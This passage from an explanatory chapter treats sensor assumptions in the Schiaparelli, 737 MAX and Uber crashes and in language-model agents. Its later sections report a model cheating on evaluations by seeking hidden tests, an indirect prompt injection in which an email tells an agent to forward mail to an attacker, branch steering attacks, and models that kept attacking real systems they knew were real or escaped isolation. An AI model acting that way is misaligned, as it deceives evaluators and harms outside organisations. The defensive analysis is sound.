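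That assumption is harmless if the flag clears quickly. According to ESA's inquiry report, *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the project believed the flag would stay set for 15 milliseconds. Nobody had recorded the true figure when accepting the sensor, and nobody tested its behaviour in saturation afterwards. Lakdawalla (2016) quotes an ESA statement that the saturation lasted about one second. By then, the estimated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software treated the lander as nearly upside down. If the error grew evenly over that second, it would have been only about 2.5 degrees after 15 milliseconds. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded with the shorter time.

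The sensor soon recovered, and the swinging died down to less than 3 degrees. The sensor satisfied the finitely-many-failures assumption for the rest of the descent, but the estimate stayed wrong because the program added each new, correct rotation rate to a total that was already wrong. The error remained in the program's state, like the rescue robot's false belief that a square is empty.

The radar worked too. But the cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a true distance of 4 kilometres became an altitude of roughly −3.9 kilometres. The rest of the sequence followed from this number:

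1. The software compared the radar's data with the motion it had calculated from the other sensor. The two disagreed for more than five seconds.
2. It accepted the radar data anyway, on the reasoning that the lander could not land without the radar.
3. Since the calculated altitude was below the limit for releasing the parachute, it released the parachute, 86 seconds after triggering its deployment.
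4. It fired the braking thrusters, and switched them off again once the calculated energy of the lander was low enough. A large negative altitude satisfied this condition at once.

ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander then fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 540 km/h.

The comparison in step 1 detected a real inconsistency, but the response was wrong because the designers had planned only for a faulty radar. As Tolker-Nielsen notes, they did not fear a wrong orientation, so the software combined a correct radar measurement with a wrong orientation estimate. The inquiry recommended simple checks for later missions: altitude cannot be negative, and it cannot change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within a second. The radar was on for about 30 seconds before the parachute's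 release, so such a check could have detected the problem early. The software would still have needed another way to land, and the inquiry suggested using the radar to work out the lander's tilt.

The 15-millisecond figure rested on another assumption, that the sensor would not seriously saturate. This came from parachute simulations that left out how the parachute's area pulsates at supersonic speed. After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran its own, more detailed model, and a significant number of the simulated descents exceeded the sensor's range. The inquiry found no sign of a defect in the sensor. The rotation was real, and the false assumption was about how the parachute would behave.

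### Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor at a time

The crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people in total. Both aircraft were 737 MAXs with a function called MCAS, which was designed to lower the nose if the angle of attack became too high while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. It therefore relied on that sensor always being correct, with the pilots as the fallback.

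On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right one read about 15. Both errors lasted until the crash, so a filter that waits for a reading to return to normal would not have helped. Comparing the two sensors would have revealed a fault at once.

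MCAS lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, and the stabiliser stayed where MCAS left it. The pilots could turn it back with switches on the control column. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again, and the original version had no limit on how many times one wrong sensor could trigger it. On Qantas Flight 72, by contrast, a false angle could trigger a dive command for only about two seconds at a time.

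Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to recognise and stop the stabiliser's movement. Its simulator tests reproduced that movement but not the sensor fault behind it. In the real flights, the fault triggered MCAS and also made the pilots' task harder by setting off a stall warning and false readings of speed and altitude. If the assessment treated the pilots as an independent safeguard, it overstated the protection, much as a calculation for redundant sensors does when it assumes they fail independently but a power dip can disable them all.

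In November 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration approved a revised design in which MCAS compares both sensors and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ too much. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and the pilots can always counter it with the control column. The comparison cannot show which sensor is wrong, so it is useful only because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. The full flight control system of an A330 cannot do without angle-of-attack data as easily, which is one reason it has three units.

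### Tempe: a track that kept starting again

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not on a crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until it hit her.

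The software assigned each detected object to a class, such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian, and predicted its path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of the class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. If the class changed, the software no longer used the earlier positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. The log shows the effect:

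| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
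| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian, but the software could predict her path only if her classification stayed the same for long enough, and no part of the software guaranteed that. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification would not have been enough by itself, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could predict that they would cross only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians while it observed their movement.

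Schiaparelli's software kept an error that it should have discarded. The bottle robot recovers from errors because each batch of percepts replaces the last, but a program that predicts movement has to compare several readings. Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions when the object's class was in doubt. It should have kept them, because they were correct whether the object was a bicycle or a car.

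The delay left the car too little distance to stop. In normal operation, the software braked at no more than 7 m/s² and increased its braking by no more than 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop from its speed of 20 m/s. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash. At 1.2 seconds, when the software first predicted that she would be fully in the car's path, it was only about 22 metres away.

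A second timing rule then suppressed braking for one second, because avoiding the collision required harder braking than the limits allowed. Uber had added this delay because false detections might otherwise cause violent and needless manoeuvres. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television programme. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It did not brake hard because its rules permitted maximum braking only if that could still prevent the collision. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (about 63 km/h).

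The delay reduced responses to false detections but also slowed the response to real hazards. It relied on the assumption that the operator would notice a hazard within a second without help. Volvo had built the car with its own collision-avoidance system, but this was switched off during Uber's tests.

Airbus's filter (1.2 seconds), Schiaparelli's saturation rule (15 milliseconds) and Uber's braking delay (1 second) each used a fixed time within which the designers expected a problem to end. None of the three systems had a safe response if the problem had persisted or returned when that time ran out. Such a constant is a sensor assumption, so an engineer who finds one in a program can ask what evidence supports the number and what the program does if it is wrong.

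After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when this can only soften the impact. It also put a second operator back in each car. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the investigators the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact.

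### Glare, barriers and false satellite signals

Later road cases involve similar assumptions. In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in about 2.4 million vehicles. It did so after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in which conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. The investigation concerns whether the software can detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras and respond in time, which is the task of a monitor.

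In May 2025, the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 cars because they could drive into chains, gates and similar barriers. The company had counted 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, none with injuries, and had already updated the software. In the same month, its competitor Zoox recalled 270 vehicles after one of them wrongly predicted another car's movement and collided with it in Las Vegas. Cars that run the same software share its flaws, which a single update can correct in all of them.

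Aircraft have a comparable problem with satellite navigation. *Jamming* drowns out the satellites' signals, so the receiver loses its position. *Spoofing* imitates the signals, so the receiver calculates a false position and reports it as valid. In June 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the airline association IATA reported that losses of the GPS signal had increased by 220% between 2021 and 2024. Signal loss is easier to handle than spoofing because the receiver can report that it has no signal. A count of lost signals can miss spoofing, because a spoofed receiver can keep reporting positions without interruption.

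Extra satellite receivers on the same aircraft do not help against spoofing, because they all pick up the same false signal. Comparing position readings helps only if at least one comes from a source the attacker does not control, such as ground beacons or an inertial system, which tracks position from the aircraft's accelerations and rotations.

Many aircraft, however, use satellite positions to correct the slow drift of their inertial systems. If the false position moves away from the true one gradually enough to pass the plausibility checks, it can also corrupt the inertial position, which is then no longer an independent source. The error can remain after the aircraft has left the affected area and the receivers are right again. A false position or altitude can also set off terrain warnings at cruising height, and crews who have learned to ignore these may ignore a real one later in the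 flight. To recover reliably, the crew or the software therefore has to stop the satellite corrections while they are suspect, and afterwards check the stored position against a source that the false signal never reached.

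## Software agents: tool results and tests as sensors

A software agent built on a language model can read email, change code and operate a web browser, but it learns about the results only from text and images. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that runs such an agent. The model receives the conversation so far and either answers the user or requests a *tool call*, such as reading three emails. An ordinary program carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation, which then goes back to the model.

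Each tool result is a percept, and so is a statement about the environment in the operator's instructions. The model may have no way to check that statement.

| Percept | What the agent may conclude | Why the conclusion may be false |
|---|---|---|
| Text of an email or web page | What the text claims about the world | The writer is mistaken or lying |
| Screenshot | Which buttons are on the screen and what they do | An advert imitates a button |
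| Passed test | The code does what the user asked for | The test covers only part of the request |
| Statement in the instructions | What kind of environment the agent is in | The operator is mistaken |

The tool can work perfectly in all these cases. An email tool that returns the exact text of an email is accurate about the text, even if what the email says is false. A sensor assumption for a software agent therefore has to specify which fact the percept is supposed to establish.

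### The no-false-success theorem

An agent that works unattended may report success without having checked its work. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) presents a system meant to prevent this. A language model turns the user's goal into a plan with several states. Each state has a *gate*, a check that a computer can run, such as a test of the code. After each piece of the agent's work, the system runs the current gate and moves on only if the gate passes. Otherwise, the agent tries again, up to a limit. A run ends in DONE or STALL, and only DONE is a claim of success.

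Let G be the goal and gₛ the condition that state s is supposed to bring about. The theorem has three assumptions:

- *Gate soundness*: if the check for state s passes, gₛ holds.
- *Floor enforcement*: a run reaches DONE only through checks that actually ran and passed.
- *Plan coverage*: the conditions gₛ along any path to DONE together imply G.

The conclusion is that a run ends in DONE only if G holds. To prove this, suppose a run ends in DONE. Floor enforcement guarantees that every check on its path ran and passed. Gate soundness then implies that every condition on the path holds, and plan coverage implies that G holds when those conditions do.

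Gate soundness is the sensor assumption. It corresponds to the half of correct_sensors that excludes false detections, and it allows any number of missed ones. A check that passes wrong work can let the run end in DONE with the goal unmet, while one that rejects correct work only stalls the run. The theorem is a safety property, so a system that always stalls satisfies it.

Missed successes don't invalidate the theorem, but they can leave the user with a stalled run, and an agent that tries again may replace correct code with wrong code. Retries also make small errors in a gate more dangerous. If a gate has a 2% chance of passing each wrong attempt, independently of the others, the chance that it passes at least one of ten wrong attempts is about 18%.

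The proof also doesn't account for changes made after a check passes. A passed check shows that a condition held when the check ran, but the goal usually requires all the conditions to hold at the end. Suppose the second gate confirms that the old tests still pass, and the agent then causes one of them to fail while working on the fourth state. The run can end in DONE with broken code even though every gate gave a correct result. The plan can prevent this by rerunning all its checks after the last change.

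### How well the assumptions held

Deng treats gate soundness and floor enforcement as properties of the system's code and verifies them with unit tests. Unit tests suit floor enforcement because they can check whether the system reaches DONE without running a gate. But gate soundness also depends on the gates themselves, and the language model writes new ones for each goal. Deng describes the rate of false passes as measurable but gives no figure.

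Plan coverage failed in early trials. With the weakest model, three of seven runs ended in false claims. One goal asked for a file named "hello.py", but the gates referred to "hellopy.py". Deng then added an audit that examines the plan before the agent starts. A short script looks for the file names, tests and safety requirements mentioned in the goal, and a second language model compares the plan with the goal.

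Deng's main experiment compared the system, called Autopilot, with Reflexion, in which an agent reviews its own attempts, and StateFlow, which follows a plan but can claim success without passing checks. The tasks were 20 small programming problems with traps and 50 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of problems from open-source projects. Each system ran every task five times with each of three models, for a total of 1,050 runs per system. Tests hidden from the agents determined whether the work was correct.

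| | Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims of success | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| False claims of success | 10 | 85 | 263 |
| Correct work without a claim | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| Stalls | 928 | 674 | 488 |
| Share of claims that were false | 11% | 48% | 47% |

(The paper prints 85 true claims for Autopilot, but its row then adds up to 1,055, and the percentages in the text imply 80.)

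Deng emphasises that Autopilot made false claims in only 0.95% of runs. The last row of the table is more relevant to a user who has just received a claim of success. On SWE-bench Lite, Autopilot claimed success five times and was wrong each time. An appendix also lists three runs as stalls although they ended in DONE and failed the hidden tests. Including them raises the share of false claims to 14%. The number of false claims is low in large part because the audit stopped 866 of the 928 stalled runs before the agent did anything.

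The false claims are consistent with the theorem, but they mean that at least one of its assumptions failed in each of those runs. Deng attributes all ten to plan coverage, but the data cannot confirm this because false passes were not measured. The attribution also depends partly on how gₛ is defined. Suppose a gate tests a program on one example, and a wrong program passes. The gate is unsound if gₛ means "the program works", but if gₛ means only "the program works on this example", the gate is sound and the plan does not cover the goal.

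### How often real checks are wrong

Checks written by people also produce both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a set of 500 programming problems that experts had already screened for faulty tests. For each problem, an agent receives a description of a bug and must write a fix that passes all of the problem's hidden tests.

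The auditors selected 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution does not need. For example, one test imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests required features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.
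- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

These flaws affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The auditors chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the full set. In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

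Most of the flaws in the first audit are missed detections, which gate soundness permits. An agent with such gates would often stall even though its work was correct. The audit does not measure how often the tests pass wrong code, because it sampled only problems that a model had often failed.

The audit also found passes that could mislead in another way. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Its code may have been fine, but the pass is poor evidence that the model can fix unfamiliar bugs.

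Passes without the intended work can change a measurement enormously. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in terms of the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. In many runs the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Some attempts aimed to obtain information about hidden tests or the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these runs:

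| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Even the lowest figure depends on detecting the cheating, because an undetected case counts as a success. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had found for a public model in the same setup, though METR believes prompts and task wording also affect the rate.

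An agent can look for errors in its tests that let it pass, much as the cleaning robot could make its assumption false by covering its camera. The number of false passes can then rise with the agent's effort to pass, which would not happen with a sensor that errs at random. A false-pass rate measured on honest attempts may therefore be far too low for an agent that searches for ways to pass.

### Readings that carry instructions

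Assuming that a tool is a perfect sensor does not prevent attacks through outside text that the tool returns. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an instruction to send another email from the mailbox to an attacker. If the model follows it, the *indirect prompt injection* has succeeded. The email tool made no error, because the email really contains that instruction.

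A language model receives data and instructions in the same conversation, so a tool result can influence which tool it calls next and with what arguments. A wrong distance reading, by contrast, can change only the result of a fixed calculation. It may make the wheeled robot accelerate when it should brake, but it cannot give the robot a new destination. An error bound does not help with tool results, because there is no obvious way to measure how far a malicious email is from a harmless one.

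The writer can also choose the wording and timing, like an attacker who controls a sensor. Engineers can filter out such instructions or train the model to ignore them, but a low average failure rate is weak evidence that these defenses will stop an attacker who keeps looking for wording that works.

### Tracking where data came from

Several designs since 2025 restrict what untrusted text can influence, however persuasive it is. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on Simon Willison's idea of dividing the work between two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

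1. A *privileged* model receives the user's request, but no outside data, and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. An interpreter runs this program and makes its tool calls.
3. If the program needs information from untrusted text, a *quarantined* model extracts it. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it uses this information to apply a security policy.

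Suppose the plan is to read the messages in a chat channel, extract Bob's email address and send him the time of a meeting. An instruction in a message to delete files would have no effect, because the plan does not include deleting files. But someone could post a false address for Bob. The quarantined model would return it, and the interpreter would record that it came from the channel. The email would then go to the wrong person unless a policy requiring recipients to come from a trusted source blocked it.

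According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), dividing the work between two models guarantees that only the privileged model determines which calls the program contains, their order and the conditions under which they run. Untrusted data can still affect the arguments of those calls and whether the conditions are true. The policies are meant to limit this influence.

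Costa and colleagues use simpler labels in their system, FIDES. Each piece of data is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted too. Under the strictest policy, a tool call with serious consequences is allowed only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection, when it used suitable policies, but some attacks succeeded when policy checks were off.

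FIDES can make an exception for untrusted data that can take only a few values, such as a yes-or-no answer, because an attacker can fit very little information into it. Restricting the values doesn't limit how much harm a wrong answer can do, and one wrong yes-or-no answer was enough to make the rescue robot fail.

### What these designs prove

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can prevent secret data from flowing directly to places where an attacker can read it, but the attacker may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove a stronger result for a small programming language for agents. Roughly, if two runs differ only in data that must not influence a result, the result has the same probability distribution in both, apart from any effect the data has on whether the program finishes. They checked the proof by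 computer and note that CaMeL has no comparable theorem.

In a test based on a banking assistant, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The theorem does not rule out successful attacks, because a program can explicitly declare untrusted data acceptable, and the policies may permit too much. *SPA* (2026) similarly notes that when each tool has a separate policy, security depends on every policy being correct and complete. The rules in *APPA* (2026) hold whatever the language model does, but its proofs do not cover faulty tools.

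Nikolaou and colleagues add a model checker that examines CaMeL's plan before any tool runs. For example, it can verify

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)),

where AG means "always, on every possible path" and "tainted" means that untrusted data influenced the value. The plan may then send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount depends on untrusted data. The checker can also verify liveness properties, such as that the agent eventually closes every ticket it opens. But its model records that the plan has called a tool, not that the tool worked, much as the rescue robot recorded moves it had not yet made.

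In these designs, "trusted" means that a source may influence certain actions, not that its data is true. If the company's directory lists an old address for Bob, the agent can satisfy every policy and still write to the wrong person. Labels are still useful because a program can check them before each call, whereas it usually cannot check whether a value is true. The remaining premise is that the operator has labelled the sources correctly. For example, a page that anyone can edit should not be labelled as trusted.

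Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model never receives a screenshot, so it has to plan for what might appear. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo. A separate vision model answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the answer determines which branch the program takes.

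An advert that looks like a cookie banner can therefore steer the agent into a harmful branch of its own plan, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. Policies are hard to apply here because the same click might close a banner or open a malicious website. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model, but some attacks got past each check. As with the glass door, a single cause can make both sources wrong.

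The restriction also reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) had solved on its own, the protected version solved 31 at the first attempt and 62 within five. Later work has not closed the security gap. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents another defence but leaves open how to check the meaning of free-form content.

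### A test environment that was not isolated

Costa and colleagues assume that the operator's instructions are trusted. In incidents in 2026, such instructions were the source of the false information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of how well its Claude models could break into computer systems. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner company that provided the test environment.

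Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents were in April, but neither company noticed the error until the review in July. The premise may have been false more often than six times in 141,006 runs, because a model could have had internet access without harming anyone.

Anthropic and the models both relied on the premise of isolation. Anthropic ran the tests without some of the safeguards in its public products, and writes that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". This has the form "if A, then G", with isolation as A. The models mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. Such tests often include realistic details, so the models could not tell from a realistic target that the instructions were wrong.

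Clearer evidence emerged later, and the three models reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation and never revised this belief. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases, which were not a controlled comparison. Still, the false premise cannot fully explain Opus 4.7's behaviour, since it continued after recognising that the premise was false.

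Isolation is much easier to check than the truth of an email. It is a safety property, so a single connection to the outside is enough to disprove it. Anthropic lists testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs as measures that could have prevented the incidents. A working network block also protects outside systems even if the model acts on a false assumption, like the latch that keeps the lift door shut.

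A check before the run is not always enough. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. The models made the premise of isolation false during the run, so only a check that continued while they worked could have detected the change.
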